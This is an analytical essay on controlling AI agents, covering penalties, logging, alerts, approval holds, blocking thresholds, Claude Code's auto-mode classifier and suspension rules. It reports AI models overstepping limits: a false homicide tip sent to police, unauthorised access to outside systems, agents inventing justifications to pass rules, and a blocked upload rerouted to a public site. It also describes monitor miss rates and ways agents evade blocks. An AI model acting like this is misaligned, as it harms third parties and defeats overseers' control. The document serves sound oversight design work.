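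Another part of the purchasing experiment counts against the explanation. The prompt included a board policy that made cutting costs the top priority and told staff to count fines as a cost. The policy therefore favoured the cheap supplier only where the expected fine was smaller than the saving. With a "likely" fine of $7,200 and a saving of $2,400, the certified supplier was cheaper on average if the chance of a fine was above one in three. The models could see the penalty, and it counted towards their goal, yet Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek and Grok complied 4% of the time, and Gemini and Gemma never did. With the same fine but no board policy, the same five models had complied at least 86% of the time.

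These models seem to have followed the policy's general aim, to save money, without doing the arithmetic. This suggests more broadly that a penalty works mainly by changing which instruction dominates the agent's decision. That would explain the strong effects of a reminder from the legal department, a colleague's deadline and the market notices. If so, an operator can often get the same result by changing the instruction and omitting the penalty.

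None of the three main experiments varied the agent's goal and the visibility of the penalty separately, so both explanations are still conjectures. A direct test would give Anchor a profile that rewards earning money and keep the town's penalties the same. The experiments also mostly used cheap or fast models from 2025 and early 2026, and the strongest models that companies now use may calculate better.

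### Which premises of responsive regulation survive

Ayres and Braithwaite's case for starting with persuasion assumed that firms have different motives, which the regulator doesn't know in advance. Models also vary widely, with average compliance in the purchasing experiment ranging from 43.5% to 89.5% under identical conditions. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance. But an operator can test a model in the same situation hundreds of times before deploying it, which an inspector can't do with a nursing home. The operator can also read the agent's instructions, and Anchor's profile was a better warning of its behaviour than 54 sanctions were.

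Persuading an agent takes even less effort than persuading a firm, since it may take only a sentence, and it works on some agents. Okamoto and colleagues found that the instruction to obey the law regardless of user requests raised Grok's average compliance under pressure from colleagues by 76 percentage points, but GLM's by only 7. When the models were told that local community groups were criticising companies for using uncertified suppliers, compliance without a fine averaged 94% across the models, compared with 69% for the regulation alone. The written prohibition in the market shows that persuasion can fail when it conflicts with the agent's main instruction. Persuasion is worth trying first where a failed attempt would do little harm.

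Little evidence supports the premise that punishing first destroys an agent's goodwill. Anchor attacked agents that had reported it, but its instructions called for conflict. The small fine did undermine compliance, but nothing suggests that the models resented it, and larger fines restored most of the lost compliance. An operator can also delete the sentence about the fine. Unlike the parents in Haifa, an assistant that starts each conversation afresh won't remember the fine. An operator can therefore begin with a block without worrying about losing the agent's goodwill. The better reasons for a mild first response are that the flag may be a false alarm and that a block may interrupt legitimate work.

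The evidence partly supports the idea that a severe sanction makes milder ones work. When the rule was a command and the fine was large and likely, every purchasing model complied at least 92% of the time. In the market, each warning carried the threat of losing an entire round's profit. But the experimenters did not test the ladder without its top penalties, so nobody knows how much the warnings depended on them. For an agent like Anchor, whose goal the penalty doesn't affect, a severe sanction helps only if it makes the agent unable to break the rule.

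Escalation also assumes that the target remembers how the regulator treated it and can change. An agent's memory depends on its software. The market firms had their own notes and a fresh notice every round, while the purchasing assistants knew nothing of earlier trials. An operator can add the agent's record to its prompt, but the agent may still not change. Teo's models largely kept to one level of cooperation, and Anchor could have reformed only by disobeying its profile. In such cases, the warning needs to reach the person who can change the instructions or replace the model. If the invoice agent accepts the same forged email three times, sending all three records to whoever maintains it is more useful than sending the agent a sterner message.

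## Logging, warnings and human approval

When an agent can't learn from a violation, a person has to find out about it and respond. Logs, alerts and approval holds all fail if nobody reviews them or if the reviewer misjudges what they contain. Both failures are common, even at companies that build AI agents.

### What a log entry should contain

If a log contains only violations, someone investigating a bad payment can't tell whether the fraud check ran and found nothing or never ran at all. Besanson therefore calls for a record of every action, including the permitted ones. For the invoice agent, one record might look like this:

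| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| State before | The supplier's bank details changed yesterday. The company's account holds €212,000. |
| Action | Pay €18,400 for invoice 4471. |
| State after | The bank has accepted the payment. The account holds €193,600. |
| Checks and results | Payment limit: passed. Duplicate invoice: passed. Recent change of bank details: flagged. |
| Response | Logged, and payment allowed. |
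| Authority | The agent acted for the accounts team, under permissions that the finance director approved. |

An operator would do well to add the model version, and a copy of the invoice so that a reviewer can judge the flag.

A program can compare such records with the written rules to confirm that every applicable check ran at the right point, that the prescribed response followed, and that the agent was acting on somebody's authority. None of this requires access to the model or its prompts, so an outside auditor could do it. But as Besanson acknowledges, the comparison can find only breaches of the written rules.

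### The false tip in Philadelphia

Such a comparison could easily have missed what went wrong in a test by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. It filled in the form as though it were a witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

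The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. Most people would recognise an invented witness statement as harmful, but a program checking actions against that list might well have allowed it.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The violation went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police weren't told for another nine. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

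The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in stopping it. If a detective had read the tip in July, they might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and Anthropic's log would not have helped until late September.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Such a restriction is reasonable when nobody knows how long the next violation would go unnoticed.

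### How soon someone reads the log

How many violations a log can prevent depends on how soon someone reads it and fixes the cause.

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent duplicate two payments a day, averaging €1,500 each. If a clerk reviews the log every evening, the company overpays about €3,000 before anyone notices. If the clerk reviews it every 30 days, the overpayment could reach €90,000. Most suppliers would return the money, so logging may still be an adequate response. Logging is a poor response to a single €40,000 payment to a fraudster, because one violation causes the whole loss and the clerk has to read the entry while the bank can still recover the money.

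Sampling makes detection slower. If the clerk reads a random 5% of entries, he has a 5% chance of seeing a violation that happens once. His chance of seeing at least one violation reaches about 50% after 14 violations and 95% after about 60. In the duplicate-payment example, he would have an even chance of finding the fault after a week. That may be acceptable for duplicates, but sampling is nearly useless for catching a rare, expensive mistake.

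Reviewing every record can find rare events, but people can't read millions of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. To save time, it relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found the missed transcripts in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and discovered an incident from January.

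Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Two-stage review makes it practical to cover everything, but it misses any violation that shows none of the signs the first scan looks for. For example, an operator looking only for payments to new accounts would miss an overpayment to an old one. Some random sampling is still useful because it can find problems that nobody thought to search for. Even a perfect search, however, can't prevent violations that happened before it was run.

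### Messages to the agent and alerts to people

A warning can go to the agent or to a person, and the two work differently.

A message to the agent arrives before it acts and requires no human attention, so an operator can send thousands without tiring anyone. For example, when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fetches a web page or a file, a separate check looks for text that may be intended to hijack the agent and adds a warning to what the model reads.

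Whether warnings work depends on the model. The purchasing assistants corrected themselves more reliably when told the rule than when asked to double-check, so a warning to the invoice agent should be specific: "This supplier's bank details changed yesterday. Company policy requires confirmation by telephone." The operator can then use the log to see how often the agent changes course after a warning. If it seldom does, the warnings add little to logging alone.

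When an agent's payment triggers an alert, the person alerted can telephone the supplier, but the payment goes ahead in the meantime. Unless the action is slow or easy to reverse, the person has to be quick. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the company's own systems, a live classifier that monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action and ends the task as well as alerting a person, so the person can investigate without a deadline.

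### Alert fatigue

For decades, hospitals have used alerts that don't block the action they warn about. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors can usually override the warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

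Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after receiving too many useless ones. If only one alert in 50 matters, a doctor who dismisses all of them will save time and be right in 98% of cases. The habit causes harm only when the doctor dismisses the alert that matters, which looks much like the other 49.

Repetition seems to be a large part of the problem. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, found that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. But clinicians did not become steadily less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. This is encouraging because an operator can remove repeats more easily than it can keep staff constantly attentive. For instance,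 the invoice system could send one alert when a supplier's bank details change, instead of one for every invoice that follows.

Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. The researchers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, including 92% of those for allergy alerts but only 12% of those for alerts about patients' kidney function. The allergy alerts needed better targeting, whereas clinicians needed to take the kidney alerts more seriously. An overall override rate would have hidden this difference, so an operator should check a sample of overrides for each type of alert.

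### What people approve

People can approve an action as thoughtlessly as they dismiss an alert, so an approval hold may not be safer than an alert, even though it blocks the action until someone decides.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command, but rejected 39% of its plans for whole pieces of work.

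The 97% is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. The figure for plans isn't directly comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan to ask for something different. But plans are fewer and easier to judge than isolated commands, so asking people to approve plans is a better use of their attention. Someone or something still has to check the individual actions, because an agent can depart from an approved plan.

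Many users had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An operator that relies on holds should find out how many its staff have switched off.

Anthropic also tested people's judgement directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands:

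| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Early in a session the testers stopped about 17%, but after 50 or more requests they stopped only about 5%.

Testers also added little as a second check, catching six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted someone for every command.

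Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making the automated check the default. The participants were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file and were less likely to recognise an unusual command. Developers working on their own code might do considerably better. But these limitations don't readily explain the fall from 17% to 5% during a session, since they applied throughout.

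Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

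### When reviewers fall behind

Even a careful reviewer can handle only a limited number of holds. One invoice agent will rarely overload a reviewer, but a company might run 200 of them for its clients. If each agent pays 2,000 invoices in a working month of 160 hours, together they make 2,500 payments an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless payments would then produce 12.5 false alarms an hour, while a reviewer who needs six minutes for each can clear only ten.

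Besanson analyses this with a standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average:

average wait = *P* / (*c* × *μ* − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the number of flags per hour, *c* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is the number of flags each reviewer can clear per hour, and *P* is the chance that a flag has to wait. With one reviewer, *P* is *λ* / *μ*. If that reviewer can clear ten flags an hour and nine arrive, the average wait is 0.9 / (10 − 9) hours, or 54 minutes.

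| Flags per hour | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 12.5 | grows without limit | 3.8 minutes |

The wait rises steeply well before the reviewer is fully occupied, because flags come in clusters and someone who is busy 95% of the time has little slack for catching up. Going from eight flags an hour to 9.5 makes the average wait almost five times as long, so a small change to a detector's threshold can make a hold unworkable.

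Besanson argues that an approval process is too slow if the average wait exceeds the time within which the action can still be undone. But when a payment is on hold, there is nothing to undo yet, so the limit should be how long the supplier can wait. Checking only the average also misses long waits. If one reviewer receives five flags an hour and is idle half the time, the average wait is six minutes, but about 22% of flags would still be unopened after ten minutes if none expired. Under Besanson's ten-minute limit, the system would refuse many of those payments without anyone looking at them. A second reviewer would cut the 22% to under 1%.

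When the time for review runs out, refusal is still the right default for risky actions. If the system approved them instead, a hold would do no more than delay them when reviewers were busiest.

Besanson also suggests telling the agent the rules in advance, so that it attempts fewer forbidden actions, and argues that halving the number of flags can help a saturated queue more than hiring reviewers. In the example above, hiring helps more. Halving the nine flags an hour would cut the average wait for review from 54 minutes to about five, whereas adding a second reviewer would cut it to 1.5. But adding a few sentences to the agent's instructions costs far less than a salary, so it is worth trying first. It won't help with false alarms, because in those cases the agent has done nothing wrong.

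The formula assumes that reviewers spend as long on each flag when they are busy as when they are not, but they may hurry. If the reviewer facing 12.5 flags an hour spends four minutes on each instead of six, the backlog no longer grows without limit, and the average wait is 20 minutes. The manager sees a queue under control, although each payment now gets a third less of the reviewer's time. At 30 seconds a payment, there would be almost no queue, but the reviewer would probably be checking very little.

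So a short queue doesn't show that a hold works. A better test is to copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally add a known fraudulent payment to the queue, with a safeguard that keeps it from reaching the bank. If reviewers approve most of these payments, the operator needs fewer holds or a different control.

### When each rung is enough

Logging is enough when one violation does little harm or is easy to reverse, and when someone will read the log before repeated violations add up. A possible duplicate payment to a long-standing supplier meets both conditions if a clerk checks every few days. The false tip met neither, because a false statement to the police can do harm the first time and nobody was reading the log promptly.

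A message to the agent is enough when tests have shown that it changes what the agent does and the operator can tolerate the times it doesn't. Alerting a person works only if alerts of that type are usually worth reading and the person still has time to act. An unusually large payment scheduled for Friday can justify an alert on Tuesday, but if the payment would leave within seconds, the system needs to hold it.

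An approval hold is enough when the action can wait and requests are few enough for someone to consider each one properly. The reviewer should also be able to learn something the detector couldn't, as a finance manager does by phoning a supplier about changed bank details. If the manager will only look at the same invoice and flag, the hold adds little but delay, and the operator should choose between blocking the payment and letting it through.

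## Blocking a single action

Whether an operator should block an action depends on how likely the action is to be harmful and how much harm would come from wrongly blocking or allowing it. Blocking a genuine invoice means a supplier gets paid late, while paying a forged one may lose the money for good.

### The blocking threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. *H* includes only the loss that nobody can undo afterwards. Letting the action through costs *p* × *H* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

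*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose wrongly blocking a €10,000 payment costs €50 in staff time and late fees. If the money might go to a fraudster who would keep all of it, the threshold is 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5%. The operator should then block the payment even if it is 99% likely to be genuine. But if the suspected problem is a duplicate payment to an honest supplier, who would return the money, *H* might be only €30 of a clerk's time, which raises the threshold to 62.5%.

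The same method can compare all four responses to a single action. For the possible fraud, assume that:

- a warning costs €1 and stops half of the harmful payments
- an approval hold costs €10 in staff time and delay, and the reviewer stops 90% of the harmful payments and approves all the genuine ones

The average costs are then 10,000*p* for logging, 1 + 5,000*p* for a warning, 10 + 1,000*p* for a hold and 50(1 − *p*) for a block.

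| Chance of harm | Log | Warning | Hold | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | €1 | €1.50 | €10.10 | €50 | Log |
| 0.1% | €10 | €6 | €11 | €49.95 | Warning |
| 1% | €100 | €51 | €20 | €49.50 | Hold |
| 10% | €1,000 | €501 | €110 | €45 | Block |

Logging is cheapest when *p* is at most about 0.02%, a warning is cheapest from there up to 0.23%, and a hold is cheapest from there up to 3.8%. Few operators could estimate *p* to a tenth of a percentage point, but each threshold is more than ten times the previous one, so a rough estimate is often enough.

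The hold is worth using only if reviewers stop enough harmful payments. If they stopped just 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's study, a hold would cost more than a warning at every value of *p*. The operator should then skip the hold and start blocking when *p* reaches about 1%.

### A hospital trial of a near-absolute block

The harm done by a wrongful block is easy to underestimate. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a particular antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

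According to Penn Medicine, whose hospitals ran the trial, nearly 2,000 clinicians either received the new block or kept the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. The block stopped the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians gave up the order (didn't re-enter it within ten minutes) after 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% without it.

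The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical. The board later ended the trial after six months because four patients in the block group had received one of the drugs late, though none were harmed.

The trial counted abandoned orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether the block prevented enough serious bleeds to justify the four delays among the 194 alerts in the block group. It does show that a wrongful block may still do harm if overriding it takes too long. An operator that lets staff override blocks should measure how long an override takes on a busy day.

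Afterwards the hospitals had a pharmacist call about each such order, which works like an approval hold. This suits the combination because about 300 of their patients a year still receive it, sometimes for good reason. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom says hospitals should use hard blocks "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A payment to a sanctioned company is a similar case for the invoice agent because almost no legitimate work requires one.

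### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is the setting in which Claude Code relies on an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how software decides which tool calls to block:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading files or searching text, are on an allowlist and run without further checks. Users can add their own exceptions, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command.
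2. The agent can edit files within the project it is working on. Version control keeps earlier copies, so the user can review and reverse these edits.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is itself an AI model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the same model considers the call again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

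The first two steps are consistent with the blocking threshold. When an action can do almost no lasting damage, even a check that takes little effort may not be worth running.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This means the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and an attacker can't influence the classifier by planting instructions in a web page. But the classifier sometimes lacks useful facts. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

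More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, disabling logs and skipping safety checks. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting shared copies of the code, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic later added "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should refuse even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

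When the classifier blocks a call, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The first limit soon stops an agent that keeps trying variations of one forbidden command. The second can stop an agent that mixes forbidden commands with harmless ones and so may never reach three blocks in a row.

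### Error rates and the base rate

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and missed 17% of the cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few of those cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

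Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous. The classifier catches about 8 of them, but it also blocks about 40 of the other 9,990 (0.4%). Only 8 of the roughly 48 calls it blocks, or 17%, are dangerous.

The classifier can be worth using even though only 8 of those 48 blocks, or 17%, were correct. Suppose a dangerous call causes a loss of €1,000 and a wrongful block costs €5. Blocking a call is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%, and 17% is far above that threshold. The 40 wrongful blocks cost €200, and the 8 correct ones save about €8,000. With these costs, blocking would pay even if only one call in 40,000 were dangerous.

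The second look at each flagged call saves money here, although it lets more dangerous calls through. Anthropic reports that the quick first answer alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless calls and miss only 6.6% of the 52 cases. For the same 10,000 calls, the costs are:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0 | 10 | €10,000 |
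| Quick answer only | 849 | 0.7 | €4,906 |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 40 | 1.7 | €1,900 |

The quick answer alone would be better only if a dangerous call did more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block, so an operator should estimate both harms before tuning a detector.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or asked for a cleanup without realising that the agent would overwrite shared work. These cases are hard for a person to judge too, because the action is related to the request.

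In later tests, published in August 2026, Anthropic found lower miss rates on other kinds of action. The classifier missed 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in the study with human testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks. None of these tests repeated the original 52 cases, so they don't establish that the 17% miss rate has fallen.

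In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode.

### What agents do after a block

A wrongful block costs more if the agent can't carry on afterwards. If every block ended the session and wasted €200 of work, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.5% to 16.7%. Blocking would then barely be worthwhile, because 17% of the blocked calls are dangerous, just above that threshold. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way after a wrongful block, so all that is lost is a single retry.

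Weaker agents often don't find another way when an action is blocked. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Software checked each tool call against formal rules and refused any that broke them. In one version the agent learned only that the call had not run, and in the other it also learned which rule it had broken and got a hint about how to comply.

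| | Refusal only | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations reduced repetition and helped agents recover, for instance by asking a customer for the missing confirmation. Agents also completed more tasks, but that increase could be due to chance. Recoveries remained rare even with explanations, partly because the rules prohibited some actions altogether. The largest model had only 27 billion parameters, and its recoveries rose from 3 to 10, so stronger agents may benefit more from explanations.

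An explanation doesn't help the agent if it is wrong. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to book a flight while DynaGuard, a separate AI model, judged its calls. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple flight searches, because it wrongly treated them all as needing the customer's confirmation. The agent repeated the same three calls until it ran out of attempts. Auto mode's limit would have brought in a person after the third block.

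An accurate explanation of why an action was blocked can show an agent how to get around the rule. In another of their tests, a customer asked for a business-class seat on a short flight, which company policy allowed only for urgent business. When the booking tool rejected the request because it gave no urgent reason, agents often invented one. AgentSpec, a rule-based system, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

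Anand and colleagues' own system blocks the call and suggests a specific permitted one, in this case the same flight in economy. With no checks, the Gemma 4 model completed 51% of a set of office IT tasks correctly in all five attempts. That figure was 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with their system. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, and their system also reminds agents of unfinished steps, so the suggestions may not account for all of the improvement.

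A useful refusal for the invoice agent would be "Pay the account in the supplier register or leave this invoice for a clerk." Telling the agent that changed bank details require a confirmation note would be riskier, because the agent might write the note itself. The software should accept confirmation only from a source the agent can't write to, such as a form that the finance manager signs.

The operator also needs to limit retries. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks that return a correction and let the agent retry a set number of times. If the agent still fails, the software blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. The checks rescued 19.9% of failed tasks and had a false positive rate of 0.5%. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells agent software. The failures were mainly ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a required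 step, so the result is weak evidence about agents that persist in forbidden actions.

A more capable agent may respond to a block by finding another way to get the same result. In the October 2026 report that covered the false police tip, Anthropic described several kinds of unintended action by Claude during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than its earlier security incidents, but they are evidence against assuming that an agent will treat an obstacle as a decision it should respect.

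A block therefore has to cover the outcome as well as the tool. Auto mode's classifier is meant to judge what a command would do, so hiding a deletion inside a script shouldn't get it past the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Operators should also record workarounds separately from retries. An agent that submits the same refused payment twice may just be responding to an error message, while one that splits the payment in two has found a way past the limit.

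### Violations that only a sequence reveals

No check on a single step can catch the split payment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives another example, in which an agent reads a customer database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is permitted, but together they could leak the customers' data. Ordinary access controls don't help because they grant or withhold each permission regardless of what the agent has already done.

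The paper proposes rules that each return the probability that an agent's next action would be a violation, based on the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. The operator can compare this probability with the blocking threshold. Suppose an outside email has a 0.1% chance of leaking data if the agent has read only public price lists, and a 5% chance if it has just read the customer database. With a threshold of 0.5%, the software would send the first email and block the second, even if the text were identical. The paper does not test the proposal experimentally, and estimating these probabilities accurately may be the hardest part.

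Banning one of the two steps outright would be simpler, but it can stop a lot of legitimate work. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Attacks that directly instructed the agent to do harm succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the agents also completed only 12.5% of their harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. The ban did not reduce completion of the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes. An operator could reasonably ban outside email for an agent that never needs it and track the sequence for one that does.

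Some sequence rules need no probabilities. Sankar and colleagues' software can require that an earlier event has happened, that it was the most recent relevant one, or that a condition has held since that event. For example, an agent may have to look up an order before changing it. In the customer-service tests, about a quarter of the 1,702 calls the software stopped broke a rule of this kind. The software also reserves a one-time action before sending it, so if the bank's connection failed halfway through a payment, the invoice agent couldn't pay again just because it had received no reply.

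Some breaches show up only in a record that covers more than one agent. A bank might keep its advisory and trading agents apart so that confidential news of a merger can't influence trades. If the advisory agent reads about the merger and then gives the trading agent a task, they breach that separation even though each may have stayed within its own permissions.

An agent can also break a rule by leaving out a step. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, an agent that installs software must scan it first and archive the scan report afterwards. If the agent stops before archiving the report, there is no forbidden call to block. Their system therefore treats finishing the task as an action and blocks it while required steps remain. In this set of tests, the system let the agent finish anyway after 25 tool calls, so that an agent that couldn't complete those steps wouldn't get stuck. An operator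 would do better to pass the unfinished task to a person at that point.

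## Automatic suspension and the way back

A block stops only the violations a detector recognises. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had gone too far, and a faulty agent left in service keeps producing such cases. Suspension prevents the harm the detector would have missed, but the operator also loses all the agent's useful work.

### When suspension is worth its cost

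Let *q* be the chance that the agent is faulty and *n* the number of harmful actions that a faulty agent would attempt during the suspension. Let *m* be the share that the detector would miss, *H* the loss from each miss, and *V* the value of the work that the agent would otherwise have done. If the alternative is to keep blocking whatever the detector catches, suspension pays when

*q* × *n* × *m* × *H* > *V*

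Suppose a faulty invoice agent would attempt ten fraudulent payments of €10,000 each in a week, and the detector would miss 17% of them. If the agent is certainly faulty, the expected loss is €17,000. If a week without the agent costs €3,000 in overtime and late fees, suspending it has the lower expected cost once *q*, the chance of a fault, exceeds about 18%. In the earlier example of repeated flags, that chance was 9% after one flag and 50% after two, so the operator should suspend the agent after the second flag.

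With a detector that missed only 1%, the expected loss would be at most €1,000, and suspension would cost more than it saved even if the agent were certainly faulty. But an operator should be slow to rely on that miss rate, because misses tend to cluster. A fraudster who finds one email that gets past the detector will send it again.

A narrower restriction can be better than either. Suppose the operator limits the agent to established suppliers and small payments, which prevents 90% of the missed losses and costs €600 a week in lost work. After a single flag, the restriction saves about €1,380 and is already worthwhile. Full suspension would cost another €2,400 and prevent at most another €1,700 of losses, so it would never be worth the extra cost. Suspension makes most sense when the operator doesn't know which of the agent's powers are dangerous.

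### Counting blocks

Many automatic stops depend on a count. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in a session, and Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4%. Suppose an agent makes only harmless calls, and each wrongful block is independent of the others:

| Calls in the session | Average number of wrongful blocks | Chance of reaching 20 |
|---|---|---|
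| 1,000 | 4 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 3,000 | 12 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 16 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 40 | over 99.9% |

A limit of 20 is very safe for a short session but useless for a very long one, because false alarms accumulate even when the agent behaves well.

Suspending agents based on their rate of blocks avoids this problem. If the system suspends an agent only after 20 blocks within its latest 1,000 calls, fewer than one sound agent in 20,000 will reach the limit in 5,000 calls. A badly faulty agent, blocked on 5% of its calls, will still reach it after about 400 calls.

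But an agent that triggers blocks on 1% of its calls, two and a half times the normal rate, will usually stay under that limit. To catch it, the operator can let the permitted total grow with the number of calls. A limit of 35 after 5,000 calls would stop about 99% of such agents and only 0.15% of sound ones. Rubinstein's rule for accidental offences also compares the whole record with what chance alone would produce.

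An agent often retries a similar command after a block, and the classifier may misjudge it again for the same reason. Three wrongful blocks in a row may therefore be more likely than they would be if errors were independent. In that case, the chance would be 0.004³ for any particular three calls and about one in 16,000 for a session of 1,000 calls.

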